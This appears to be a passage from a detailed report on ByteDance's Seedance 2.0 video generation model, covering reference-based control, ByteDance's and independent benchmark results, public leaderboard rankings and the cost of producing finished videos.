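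Users who need exact cuts can still generate the shots separately and join them. Zeng and colleagues built a system that does this automatically and passes descriptions and earlier pictures from shot to shot. With Wan 2.7, the system raised the score for shot length from 55.6 to 91.3, about the same as Kling 3.0's. But the score for how well picture and sound match within each shot fell from 43.6 to 27.7, and systems of this kind did worse at transitions where objects in the two shots have to line up.

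## How reference images, clips and sounds control the output

Seedance 2.0 lets users attach images, video clips and sound recordings, called references, and say in the prompt what the model should copy from each. ByteDance calls this reference-to-video. Users can specify a particular face, dance or voice this way, which they can't do with words alone. The company hasn't explained how the network handles references, but it has published instructions and test results.

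### Attaching files and assigning roles

Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026) describes how to use reference files in Firefly, Adobe's service for AI images and video. The user uploads up to 12 files, and Firefly names each one by its type and order, so the first picture becomes Image1 and the first recording becomes Audio1. To refer to a file, the user types @ and its name in the prompt. Adobe's example, "@Image1 is a person holding the object in @Image2", takes the person from one picture and the object from another. Firefly rejects references that contain real human faces.

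Naming a file is often not enough, because most files contain several things that the model could copy. A clip of a woman dancing in a kitchen shows her face, her dress, the room, her steps and a camera movement. A user who wants only the steps should say so in the prompt. fal's *How To Use Seedance 2.5* (2026), a guide by BytePlus to the next version of the model, also recommends stating what not to copy. One of its prompts tells the model to copy the pace of a potter's hand movements from a video, but not the potter's identity, clothes or surroundings.

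The same guide warns against writing that images 1 to 4 show four characters "respectively", because this doesn't tell the model which character is in which image. It also advises against describing a movement that a reference video already shows, since the description may conflict with the video. Version 2.0 uses the same @ notation, so the advice probably applies to it too. Luma AI's *Seedance 2.0 Complete Guide* suggests using images for appearance, videos for movement, camera work and effects, and sound for rhythm, mood and speech.

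A picture can also serve as the first frame, which Firefly users set separately from references. The clip should then open with that picture, including its background, lighting and pose. A reference picture doesn't have to appear in the clip. If a user supplies a drawing of a knight, the clip can first show the knight from behind, in a forest that isn't in the drawing.

### A storyboard and three other pictures

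One of the demonstration prompts in ByteDance's launch announcement uses four pictures to make a fifteen-second "healing" (soothing or heart-warming) short film. The first picture contains a shooting script with a storyboard. The other three are references for the character, the scene and the props. The prompt includes no instructions about what to ignore in each picture, but the assigned roles imply it.

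| Picture | What the model should copy | What it should probably ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | The storyboard, shot sizes, camera movements, "visuals" and wording | The people and places in the panels |
| Image 2 | The character | The character's pose and background |
| Image 3 | The scene | Any people in the picture |
| Image 4 | The props | The surface they lie on |

The model first has to read the panels in the right order and interpret any notes or arrows. It then has to replace the figure in each panel with the character from Image 2, at the size and angle shown there. If a panel shows the character from behind and Image 2 shows only the front, the model must generate the back of the head and keep it the same in later shots. It must also give the props a believable size, which Image 4 may not show.

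The prompt tells the model to follow the "visuals" in Image 1, although the character, scene and props come from other pictures. A model could take this as an instruction to copy the storyboard's drawing style. Following the advice in BytePlus's later guide, a user could add that Image 1 supplies only the order and framing of the shots. Captions copied from the storyboard may also contain mistakes, since ByteDance lists inaccurate text among the model's weaknesses. The user supplies no recording, which leaves the music and voices to the model.

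### Which inputs the models accept

ByteDance's technical report compares four models on 22 tasks, each defined by what the user supplies and what the model should do with it. Kling 3 Omni is Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 model that accepts references, and Kling O1 is an older Kuaishou model. Vidu Q2 Pro is from ShengShu Technology, another Chinese developer. The table groups the tasks and shows how many each model supports.

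| Type of task | Tasks | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3 Omni | Vidu Q2 Pro | Kling O1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Motion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Visual effects | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Style | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Editing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Continuation and extension | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **20** | **9** | **13** | **10** |

None of the four can edit the sound of an existing video or combine a subject's look and voice from a clip with a separate recording. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists audio among the things Seedance 2.0 can edit, which conflicts with ByteDance's own table. BytePlus's guide gives prompts for editing sound in version 2.5, such as removing the background music but keeping the dialogue.

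The comparison makes Seedance 2.0's lead look somewhat larger than it is. ByteDance left out Google's Veo 3.1, which can extend clips it generated, so Seedance isn't the only model with that ability. The total also counts closely related tasks separately, such as continuation with and without a picture of the subject. Vidu's total of 13 may be too high, because the table lists it as able to combine a picture and a recording, but the technical report later says that only Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3 Omni can do this.

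### How well the models use references

ByteDance's raters scored each model from 1 to 3 on whether it performed the requested task, and from 1 to 5 on how closely the result matched the reference. The technical report calls these measures "task following" and "reference alignment". The table compares Seedance 2.0 with the highest-scoring competitor on each measure. "First video" is one of ByteDance's subject tasks, but the company doesn't explain the name.

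| Task | Task following (1–3): Seedance 2.0 | Best competitor | Reference alignment (1–5): Seedance 2.0 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject from an image | 2.80 | 2.71, Kling O1 | 3.18 | 2.71, Kling O1 |
| Subject from a video | 2.95 | 2.67, Kling 3 Omni | 3.35 | 2.50, Kling 3 Omni |
| Subject from a "first video" | 2.89 | 3.00, Sora 2 | 3.27 | 3.27, Sora 2 |
| Subject from an image and a sound | 2.29 | 2.11, Kling 3 Omni | 2.37 | 2.05, Kling 3 Omni |
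| Motion | 2.60 | 2.20, Kling 3 Omni | 2.64 | 1.97, Kling 3 Omni |
| Style | 2.57 | 2.15, Vidu Q2 Pro | 2.37 | 1.85, Vidu Q2 Pro |
| Editing | 2.20 | 2.29, Kling O1 | 3.79 | 3.03, Kling O1 |
| Continuation | 2.88 | None tested | 3.18 | None tested |
| Extension | 1.93 | 2.78, Veo 3.1 | 3.28 | 3.44, Veo 3.1 |

In ByteDance's tests, Seedance 2.0 has the highest overall score on all five qualities measured. It leads by 3.03 to 2.37 on reference alignment and by 3.24 to 2.38 on motion quality. But it loses on some individual tasks, most clearly on extension. It is also better at performing the right task than at copying references closely. Its alignment scores for motion, for style and for an image with a sound are all below 3, the level that ByteDance counts as usable.

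### Subjects and voices

For subject reference, the user supplies a picture or video of a person, animal or object, and the model puts that subject into a new scene. When given a picture, Seedance 2.0 got full marks for task following on 80% of its clips, compared with 74% for Kling O1 and 50% for Kling 3 Omni. When given a video, Seedance got full marks on 95%. A video can show the subject from several angles, so the model has to fill in less of its appearance. However, Kling 3 Omni and Vidu matched the subject about as closely with a picture as with a video.

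A user can also combine a picture with a voice recording to make the character in the picture speak with that voice. On this task, Seedance 2.0 scored only 2.29 out of 3 for task following and 2.37 out of 5 for alignment. ByteDance calls the combination difficult for both models it tested. The model has to generate the connection between the two inputs itself, because the picture doesn't show how the mouth moves in speech and the recording doesn't show the speaker.

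ByteDance also admits that in scenes with several subjects, the model can leave one out or mix up their features. When given several pictures of the same object, the model can treat each view as a separate object. In an example in fal's guide that uses four views of a desk lamp, BytePlus therefore states that the video must contain only one lamp.

### Movement and the first frame

For motion reference, the user supplies a video of a movement, such as a dance, and the model gives the same movement to a different subject. The user can describe the new subject in words or supply a picture, either as a reference or as the first frame. Seedance 2.0 copied movements more closely than its competitors, with an alignment score of 2.64, compared with 1.97 for Kling 3 Omni, 1.68 for Kling O1 and 1.14 for Vidu. Vidu's results often bore little resemblance to the reference.

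Seedance 2.0 did much worse at preserving the first frame, scoring 2.71 out of 5, compared with 4.31 for Kling 3 Omni and 3.46 for Kling O1. According to ByteDance, Kling 3 Omni usually keeps the first frame almost unchanged but produces weaker movement, while Seedance makes livelier videos that depart further from the picture.

The two aims can conflict from the start. Suppose the first frame shows a cartoon bear sitting at a desk, and the reference video begins with a dancer standing with one arm raised. If the generated video opens with the exact picture, the bear has to stand up before it can dance, so it falls behind the reference. If the bear starts in the dancer's position, the opening no longer looks like the picture. The framing can also conflict, because a picture cropped at the bear's waist leaves no room for footwork. Users can reduce the problem by choosing a picture that resembles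 the start of the reference video.

The trade-off doesn't hold for every pair of models, though. Seedance 2.0 scored higher than Vidu on both measures, and Kling 3 Omni scored higher than Kling O1 on both, so a better model could improve on both at once.

Seedance 2.0's low score reflects a weakness in following a starting picture and a separate movement together. But in ByteDance's ordinary image-to-video test, where no reference video prescribes the movement, it scored 3.31 for preserving the picture, slightly ahead of Kling 3.0 at 3.18. When the user supplies a movement, Kling 3 Omni looks like the better choice for an advertisement that must open with an exact picture of the product, while Seedance 2.0 looks better for a dance.

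### Effects and styles

Visual-effects reference works much like motion reference, but the model copies an effect, such as a transformation. For instance, a user could supply a picture of a teapot and a video of a statue dissolving into sand, and ask for the teapot to dissolve the same way. The model has to separate the effect from the object in the original video. ByteDance writes that competitors often fail to reproduce such effects, but it gives no separate score for Seedance 2.0 on this task and doesn't describe the model's typical mistakes.

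Style reference copies the look of a picture or video, such as its brushwork, colours or lighting. The user can also add a picture of the subject, so an ink painting of a mountain and a photograph of a bicycle could produce a moving ink painting of the bicycle, without the mountain. Seedance 2.0 got full marks for task following on 60% of its clips, compared with 33% for Vidu and 11% for Kling O1. Its alignment score was only 2.37, so its clips often matched the style loosely.

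When given a style picture and a subject picture, competing models often edited one of the pictures instead of making a new scene in the requested style. ByteDance observed this most often with Kling 3 Omni, which doesn't officially support style reference.

### Editing existing footage

To edit a video, the user supplies it and describes a change, sometimes with a picture of the replacement. The model should return the same video with only that change. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) mentions correcting users' own footage as one application.

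Even a small replacement affects much of the video. In BytePlus's example for version 2.5, a white desk lamp replaces a yellow one. The new lamp has to appear when the old one did, turn in the same way, and disappear behind a hand at the same moments. The books, desk and camera movement should stay the same. BytePlus recommends naming the original video as the only source for everything except the lamp, and saying which parts the model may change.

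Seedance 2.0 was slightly less likely than its Kling competitors to make the requested change, scoring 2.20 for task following, compared with 2.29 for Kling O1 and 2.24 for Kling 3 Omni. But it was better at leaving the rest of the video alone, scoring 3.75 out of 5 for editing consistency, compared with 3.09 for Kling 3 Omni and 2.78 for Kling O1. Ignored instructions, which also leave the original intact, can explain little of this lead because the three models' task-following scores are so close.

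In ByteDance's overall scores for editing consistency, Seedance 2.0 has a much smaller lead over Kling 3 Omni, 3.54 to 3.37. These scores appear to include preservation of the first frame, where Seedance 2.0 did badly. A weighted average of one fifth first-frame preservation and four fifths editing comes within 0.04 points of the overall score for all four models. The overall score therefore understates how well Seedance 2.0 preserves a video when editing it.

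All the models sometimes failed to follow an instruction or changed something they should have left alone. Unwanted changes would be natural if a model regenerates the entire video, but ByteDance hasn't confirmed that Seedance 2.0 works this way. Several changes at once make the task harder, and ByteDance admits that complex edits need improvement. Luma AI's *Advanced Seedance 2.0 Workflows* (2026) recommends one main goal per generation. Making each change in a separate generation also lets users check each result before continuing.

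### Continuing and extending a video

Continuation generates new shots that carry on the story of an existing video. Extension lengthens the video without a visible break, either after its end or before its beginning. The launch announcement uses "extension" for both. Its example starts with a video in the style of a Chinese painting, and the prompt describes a rider galloping to a tree, picking two blossoms and giving them to a woman on a white horse. The prompt also repeats the style, the music and the main colours, presumably to stop them from changing in the new part.

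Seedance 2.0 did well at continuation, scoring 2.88 out of 3 for task following. ByteDance still found changes in colour, missing subjects and subjects that appeared twice. It tested no other model on this task.

Seedance 2.0 scored 1.93 for video extension, compared with 2.78 for Veo 3.1. It got full marks for 32% of its extensions, while Veo did for 88.89%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Seedance accepts any uploaded video, whereas Veo extended only its own videos, which contained material it could already generate. Veo's sample may also have been very small, since a share of 88.89% is possible with as few as nine videos.

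When the model extends a clip, the new footage must match the original where the two meet. If a paper plane is gliding to the right when the original ends, it must continue from the same position, in the same direction and at the same speed. The lighting and camera must match too. If the model adds footage before the original, that footage must end where the original begins. A continuation can start with a cut, which makes small differences in position or speed less noticeable.

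Seedance 2.0's extensions still resembled the original fairly closely. Their alignment score of 3.28 was slightly higher than the 3.18 for continuation, so the low score for task following probably has another cause. The model may start a new shot when it should carry on the existing one, but ByteDance doesn't say what went wrong.

If a third of attempts succeed, a user extending a video beyond fifteen seconds needs about three attempts on average for each addition. Any fault the user accepts becomes part of the source video for the next extension.

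## How good the output is

ByteDance's raters put Seedance 2.0 ahead of every competitor they tested. Public voters also preferred it in April 2026, by smaller margins, but several newer models had overtaken it by December. Independent researchers found that it handled physics better than its rivals but still made frequent mistakes.

### ByteDance's own test

Many of the scores in the previous sections come from SeedVideoBench 2.0, which ByteDance developed with media industry experts, according to its technical report. People from advertising and game production rated subjective qualities, such as the look of a clip, in blind reviews. Software measured more objective qualities, such as motion stability.

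On the scale of 1 to 5, ByteDance counts a score of at least 3 as usable and at least 4 as satisfactory. The table compares Seedance 2.0 with the best model from another company.

| Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Best competitor | Usable | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text-to-video** | | | | |
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10, Kling 3.0 | 98% | 67% |
| Following the prompt, picture | 3.43 | 2.81, Sora 2 Pro | 85% | 51% |
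| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36, Kling 3.0 | 96% | 62% |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.76, Sora 2 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.75 | 2.78, Kling 3.0 | 93% | 68% |
| Following the prompt, sound | 3.56 | 2.92, Sora 2 Pro | 84% | 58% |
| **Image-to-video** | | | | |
| Motion | 3.35 | 2.80, Kling 3.0 | 87% | 44% |
| Following the prompt, picture | 3.46 | 2.87, Veo 3.1 | 89% | 47% |
| Preserving the starting picture | 3.31 | 3.18, Kling 3.0 | 91% | 39% |
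| Sound quality | 3.61 | 2.89, Kling 3.0 | 97% | 57% |
| Match of sound and picture | 3.54 | 2.83, Kling 3.0 | 92% | 55% |
| Following the prompt, sound | 3.70 | 2.85, Kling 3.0 | 92% | 64% |

Seedance 2.0's leads are largest for sound, where Seedance 1.5 was already ahead of most rivals. Motion improved most between versions, from 2.39 to 3.75 in text-to-video, but only 10% of text-to-video clips got the top motion score of 5.

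Each usability rate covers only one quality, so a clip rated usable for its motion can still show the wrong thing. In text-to-video, the published rates imply that between 79% and 85% of clips were usable on all three visual qualities.

### Where Seedance 2.0 doesn't lead

ByteDance writes that the model ranks first on every dimension. That is true of the overall scores, but the company's detailed tables contain exceptions.

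| Category | Quality | Seedance 2.0 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text-to-video** | | | |
| Abstract challenges | Following the prompt | 3.86 | 4.17, Sora 2 Pro |
| Framing and composition | Following the prompt | 3.13 | 3.50, Sora 2 Pro |
| Anthropomorphic motion | Following the prompt | 2.86 | 3.00, Veo 3.1 |
| Surreal motion | Aesthetics | 3.57 | 3.86, Kling 3.0 |
| Consumer visual effects | Aesthetics | 2.79 | 3.00, Seedance 1.5 |
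| **Image-to-video** | | | |
| Creative clips and portraits | Following the prompt | 3.53 | 3.87, Veo 3.1 |
| Difficult shots | Following the prompt | 3.00 | 3.38, Kling 2.6 |
| Natural phenomena | Preserving the picture | 3.44 | 3.56, Kling 3.0 |
| Japanese speech | Following the prompt, sound | 3.13 | 3.63, Seedance 1.5 Pro |

Some of these gaps are tiny. Judging by the fractions, the anthropomorphic category seems to have about seven clips per model, so Veo's lead there could come from one rating point on one clip. The loss to Seedance 1.5 Pro on Japanese speech is harder to dismiss, because the older model also followed prompts better for Korean and Portuguese speech. Chinese dialects are another weak area, scoring 2.82 for sound quality in text-to-video, compared with 4.17 for English.

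### What weakens this evidence

ByteDance designed the test and used what it learned from part of the evaluation to improve the model's aesthetics. In that part, evaluators tried to tell Seedance 2.0's clips from real footage. ByteDance didn't publish how often they guessed correctly, which would have been the most direct measure of realism in the report.

Nobody outside ByteDance can repeat the test. The report doesn't include the prompts, the number of raters, how often they agreed, or the settings for competing models. It also doesn't explain how the software measurements contributed to the scores, or whether raters saw each model's first clip or the best of several.

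The percentages indicate roughly how many clips ByteDance used. For the visual part of text-to-video, they fit 326 clips each from Seedance 2.0 and the Kling models, 315 from Sora 2 Pro and 289 from Veo 3.1. With samples this large, chance alone can't explain a lead of 0.65 points. But the clip counts differ, so the models weren't all rated on the same prompts, perhaps because Sora and Veo refused some of them.

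At least one score in the tables is impossible. Kling 2.6 has a 0.56 for following prompts for animal sounds, on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters may have given zeros to clips without the requested sound, but ByteDance doesn't mention such a rule.

### The public vote in April 2026

Arena, a website created by UC Berkeley researchers, uses public votes to give each video model a score. A visitor sees two clips without the models' names and picks the better one.

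On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 ranked first in Arena's text-to-video ranking with 1,450 points, 79 ahead of Veo 3.1. It was also first in image-to-video with 1,449, 29 ahead of xAI's Grok Imagine. Arena marked both scores as preliminary.

A formula converts the gap between two scores into an expected share of wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

- $d$ is the higher-rated model's lead in points.
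- $P$ is the share of votes it should win against the other model, leaving out ties.

The text-to-video lead is $d = 79$, so $10^{-79/400}$ is about 0.635 and $P$ is 1/1.635, or about 61%. The image-to-video lead is 29 points, so $10^{-29/400}$ is about 0.846 and $P$ is about 54%. Voters would therefore prefer Veo 3.1 in roughly two of every five text-to-video comparisons, and Grok Imagine in almost half of the image-to-video ones.

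Seedance's 29-point lead in image-to-video was small but probably real, because the margin of error for its score was only 11 points. *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, from the video service Ponpon, advises readers to treat gaps of less than 30 to 50 points as ties, which makes sense for someone choosing a model for one video.

These leads look modest compared with ByteDance's own results. Suppose voters saw random pairs of clips from Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1, always preferred the one with the higher SeedVideoBench score, and split evenly on ties. Seedance 2.0 would then win about 85% of the time on motion, 78% on aesthetics and 75% on following the prompt. Its expected share on Arena was 61%.

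The two results are compatible. Arena's voters judge a whole clip and have different tastes, while ByteDance's raters look for specific faults. ByteDance's prompts also include many difficult tasks, such as combat and long scripts, where weaker models fail more visibly. Someone who wants a simple clip of a dog on a beach may see little difference between models.

### Rankings in late 2026

Seedance 2.0's score on Arena kept rising after April, but better models came out. The table shows its text-to-video results. The figures for 10 June come from a copy of the ranking on the website Agentpedia.

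| Date in 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | Closest rival or leader | Expected share of votes for Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 1,450, first | 1,371, Veo 3.1 | 61% |
| 12 May | 1,457, first | 1,435, Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 | 53% |
| 10 June | 1,466, second | 1,527, Google's Gemini Omni Flash | 41% |
| 1 December | 1,480, seventh | 1,541, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 41% |

The May and December figures come directly from Arena (2026). In the December ranking, Seedance 2.5 had 1,487 points, only seven more than 2.0, so voters rated the two versions almost equally. Sora 2 Pro and Veo 3.1 were more than 110 points behind. In the same day's image-to-video ranking, Seedance 2.0 was also seventh, with 1,479 points to the leader's 1,510.

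Arena ranks video editing separately. Seedance 2.0 led that ranking in the summer with 1,377 points, 30 more than Gemini Omni Flash, according to *google pairs nano banana update with video api*, an article in The Batch.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs similar blind votes. In June, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 points on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. Without sound, HappyHorse led 1,357 to 1,273. Sound also accounts for most of Seedance's lead over Kling 3.0, which was 118 points with sound but only 23 without it. Those leads correspond to Seedance winning about 66% and 53% of votes against Kling.

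Seedance 2.0 kept its lead longer in image-to-video. In August it still ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1,191 points to MiniMax H3's 1,184. By late October it was seventh on Artificial Analysis' revised list, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, but only 19 points behind the leader, MiniMax H3. Given the margins of error, its true position could be anywhere from second to seventh. The votes on the revised list come from evaluators vetted by Artificial Analysis, not the general public.

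### Independent tests of physics

*Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether picture and sound behave as they would in reality. For example, when a hand turns up a volume knob, the music should get louder. The researchers wrote 268 prompts of this kind, plus 53 that ask for impossible events, such as thunder before the lightning. Three people checked each eight-second clip against a list of statements. A clip passed only if the majority agreed with every statement about its physics.

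| Type of prompt | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 Omni | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing important changes | 73% | 43% | 32% |
| An action changes the sound | 55% | 27% | 12% |
| The surroundings change | 72% | 25% | 14% |
| **All realistic prompts** | **66%** | **34%** | **22%** |
| Impossible events | 21% | 19% | 11% |

This is the strongest independent evidence for Seedance 2.0's quality, because people rated the clips and the gap is large. But a third of the clips broke the laws of physics.

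The low result for impossible events suggests that the model tends to produce what normally happens, even when the user asks for something else. But in ByteDance's test, prompts that defy reality were among Seedance's best categories, scoring 4.29 for following the prompt. That score covers only the picture and gives credit for partial success, whereas many of Cui and colleagues' prompts also require a sound that doesn't normally go with the event, at the right moment.

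*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) compared videos from eight models with computer simulations of objects falling, bouncing or colliding. Each model received the first frame and a short description of each of 100 simulated scenes. Seedance 2.0 and its Fast variant followed the simulated paths most closely, but Seedance 2.0's typical position error was still about twice the distance that the objects moved. Kling 3.0's was 2.8 times that distance.

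The two Seedance models ranked last for how closely whole frames resembled the simulation. Their backgrounds showed little distortion once Jain and Wu corrected for camera movement, so the models may have moved the camera despite instructions to keep it still. The researchers also compared each clip with only one outcome, but a slightly different bounce can be just as believable.

Other researchers have found that Seedance 2.5 still has serious problems with physics. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software to measure the positions, speeds and shapes of objects in generated clips. In text-to-video, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 out of 100 for matching the description but only 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws, though that was the best of six models. *PhyRubric* (2026) gave it an average of 44.2%, the highest of ten models, compared with 36.2% for Veo 3.1.

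*SciWorldBench* (2026) tested video models on pairs of science experiments in which changing the conditions should change the result. Seedance 2.5 scored highest of ten models, at 24.8%. In more than half of the pairs with a clear result, it showed the same outcome both times. A model can evidently make a convincing video of an experiment without correctly predicting the result. Seedance 2.0 probably has the same weakness.

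### Consistency and completing a task

Seedance 2.0 did well on consistency between shots in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Its results were less favourable in *SemComp-Bench* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave models a picture and asked for a particular result, such as folding the banknote in the picture into a turtle. An AI model then judged the clips.

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average pass rate of seven models, 91.8%, on checks for faults such as blur and flicker. It showed the requested result in 83.9% of clips, but only 20.0% of clips passed all four checks for completing the task, which placed it fifth. This was mainly because important objects changed or disappeared in more than half of the clips. One of the four checks also failed clips with an abrupt change of viewpoint, which put models that often cut between shots at a disadvantage. The other six models were all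 open, and the comparison didn't include Kling 3.0 or Veo 3.1.

Results were better in *KeyFrame-Compass* (2026), where models made a video from a set of key pictures. Seedance 2.0 came first among six models that generate sound, scoring 0.807 overall to Gemini Omni Flash's 0.744. It wasn't the best at matching the key pictures or at general video quality, but it had no weakness as large as its rivals'. It also scored highest, at 51.0, in *VGI-Bench* (2026), a test of visual reasoning that includes puzzles. *VGI-Bench* describes all the tasks as far from solved.

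### A side-by-side trial for investors

The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published seven comparisons of Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 on 11 February, the day before the official launch. *Domestic Video Model Evaluation* (2026) covered Japanese-style animation, a city at night, an animated character crying, a realistic person crying, sport, lip movements, and converting live-action footage into a Disney-style cartoon.

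Wallstreetcn found Kling more cinematic than Seedance, with better lighting, skin and facial detail, and more control over a running figure. It considered Seedance better at telling a story. Kling's cartoon conversion was stiff, while Seedance produced no result, which may have been a refusal because ByteDance had just restricted the use of real people's likenesses.

Wallstreetcn's preference for Kling's running figure conflicts with ByteDance's ratings, which put Seedance well ahead on intense sports motion, 3.79 to 2.86. Wallstreetcn gave no scores and didn't say how many clips it made or who judged them. If it made only one or two clips per prompt, luck could easily have decided the result. Its trial is more useful as an early impression from outside ByteDance than as a measurement.

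### Faults that ByteDance admits

Besides the problems already mentioned with written text, scenes with several subjects, complex edits, sound and lip movements, the technical report lists three visual faults:

- **Deformation.** Bodies and objects sometimes change shape slightly.
- **Implausible motion.** Unusual actions can look physically wrong.
- **Visual noise.** Fine detail can contain unwanted grain or shimmer.

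The detailed scores show where users are most likely to notice these faults. In image-to-video, Seedance 2.0 averaged 2.71 for motion on advanced camera movements, level with Kling 3.0, and 2.87 on everyday physical reactions. Both averages are below ByteDance's own threshold for a usable clip. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.00 on groups moving together.

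## What a finished video costs to make

Volcano Engine's first published prices for Seedance 2.0, in March 2026, came to about one yuan ($0.14) per second of video, according to TechNode (2026). A finished video costs more per second because users also pay for clips they discard, and people still have to write the script, choose the clips and edit them.

### How users pay

Jimeng sells memberships and points, and users spend the points on clips. Sixth Tone reported that members who pay more get faster processing. On CapCut, the model is available only to paying subscribers.

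Pricing in credits makes costs hard to compare. For example, GenCost calculates in *How Many Seedance 2.5 Videos Do You Get with Dreamina Basic?* (2026) that a $15 monthly plan with 1,575 credits is enough for about eight five-second clips at 720p with Seedance 2.5, or $1.76 each. BytePlus lists the same clip at $1.16, according to CometAPI, a reseller.

Companies pay Volcano Engine or BytePlus for each use of an API, which lets their own software request clips. CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that only ByteDance and some invited firms had access in early March. BytePlus also negotiates private prices, according to its listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

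BytePlus charges only for successfully generated videos. This presumably means any video the system delivers, so customers would still pay for a clip with errors, such as a main character with the wrong face.

### From pixels to a price

ByteDance's cloud services bill in tokens. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* gives the formula:

$$N = \frac{(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}) \times w \times h \times f}{1024}$$

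- $N$ is the estimated number of billed tokens.
- $d_{\text{in}}$ is the length in seconds of any video the user supplies.
- $d_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the new clip.
- $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the new clip in pixels.
- $f$ is the number of frames per second.

The divisor matches the compression in Seedance 1.0, where one token covers 1,024 pixels (16 by 16 in each of 4 frames). The number of tokens billed therefore seems to be roughly the number that the network processes.

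A 15-second video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second uses 324,000 tokens. Volcano Engine gave a figure of 308,880, which matches a slightly smaller frame of 1,248 by 704. At the launch price of 46 yuan per million tokens, 308,880 tokens cost 14.2 yuan, or 0.95 yuan per second of video. Sound costs nothing extra, according to *How Video Token Pricing Actually Works*, a guide by the reseller Segmind.

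At launch, requests that included a video had a lower price of 28 yuan per million tokens, but the supplied video counted towards the token total. Editing a fifteen-second clip therefore used about 618,000 tokens and cost 17.3 yuan, more than generating a new one.

ByteDance has since added a cheaper model and a more expensive one. Seedance 2.0 Mini, released in June, costs half as much as the standard version, according to 王's *字节Seedance 2.0Mini版定价腰斩 视频生成打响B端价格战* ("Seedance 2.0 Mini priced at half"). Seedance 2.5 went on sale through Volcano Engine's API on 7 August (第一财经, *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务*, 2026). Its token price is about 1.5 times that of 2.0, according to the reseller APIYI (2026).

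By September, dealers were offering discounts of up to 45% on Seedance 2.0 and 12% on 2.5. One dealer blamed the discounts partly on competition from MiniMax's H3, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* ("AI short-drama market peaks, Seedance starts cutting prices").

| Offer in 2026 | Per million tokens, without video input | Per million tokens, with video input | Per second at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
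| Seedance 2.0, Volcano Engine, March | 46 yuan | 28 yuan | 0.95 yuan |
| Seedance 2.0 Mini, Volcano Engine, June | 23 yuan | 14 yuan | About 0.5 yuan |
| Seedance 2.5, BytePlus | $10.70 | $6.40 | $0.23 |
| Seedance 2.0, dealer, September | – | – | 0.44 yuan, resolution not given |
| Seedance 2.5, dealer, September | – | – | 1.36 yuan |

The dealer's 0.44 yuan may be for 480p, since a 45% discount on the launch price gives 0.52 yuan at 720p. Some sellers charge much less. *AI短剧工具单价降至0.4元/秒 SkyProduction同步上线长视频及本地化功能* (伊, 2026) reported that the short-drama platform SkyProduction cut its price for Seedance 2.5 at 720p to 0.4 yuan per second in August. That is less than a third of the dealer's price, so the platform may be losing money on each clip to attract customers.

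Higher resolutions cost more, but the price rises more slowly than the pixel count. Segmind's *Seedance 2.0 Pricing* lists $7.37 per million tokens at 720p and $4.21 at 4K. A second of 4K video has nine times as many pixels as a second of 720p but costs about five times as much, roughly $0.82 compared with $0.16.

### Paying for discarded clips

A user who keeps half of the clips needs two attempts on average for each one that ends up in the film. The expected cost is

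$$C = \frac{p \times L}{s}$$

- $C$ is the expected cost of generating the film.
- $p$ is the price per second.
- $L$ is the length of the finished film in seconds.
- $s$ is the share of clips that the user keeps.

A one-minute film might consist of four fifteen-second clips. The reseller Higgsfield charges $0.30 per second, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, so each attempt at a clip costs $4.50. Segmind's guide lists a price of $0.151 per second, about half as much.

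| Share of clips kept | Average number of clips generated | Cost at $0.30 per second | Cost at $0.151 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | $18 | $9 |
| Two thirds | 6 | $27 | $14 |
| Half | 8 | $36 | $18 |
| One third | 12 | $54 | $27 |

These are averages, and the actual cost of a short film depends partly on luck. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, about one user in fourteen will need more than twelve clips and spend over $54 at the higher price.

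ByteDance's usability rates can't be used directly as $s$, because a clip has to be usable on every quality at once. In text-to-video, the six rates range from 84% to 98%. If ByteDance's raters scored the same clips on every quality, the share usable on all six could be as high as 84%, if the failures were concentrated in the same clips, or as low as 50%, if each failure was in a different clip. The one-minute film would then cost between about $21 and $36. A score of 3 out of 5 may also be too low for a paying client, and the test didn't measure whether a clip fits the one before it. On the other hand, many of ByteDance's prompts are harder than an ordinary shot.

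Users report needing different numbers of attempts depending on what they are making. A short-drama maker in Xi'an told Wallstreetcn's *Research* (2026) that a clip of about ten seconds took one or two attempts, at most three, after some work on the prompts. At that rate, the maker would keep about two thirds of the clips. Foyege, the Chinese creator of a popular AI series based on Harry Potter, often runs the same prompt many times and picks the best performance, even when the earlier clips contain no mistakes. A shot that takes twelve attempts costs twelve times the listed price.

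The share of clips that users keep also depends on the price. One director told 钛媒体 that he used to settle for disappointing Seedance clips because another attempt cost too much. When prices fall, users like him can afford to reject more clips and try again, so their bills fall by less than the price does.

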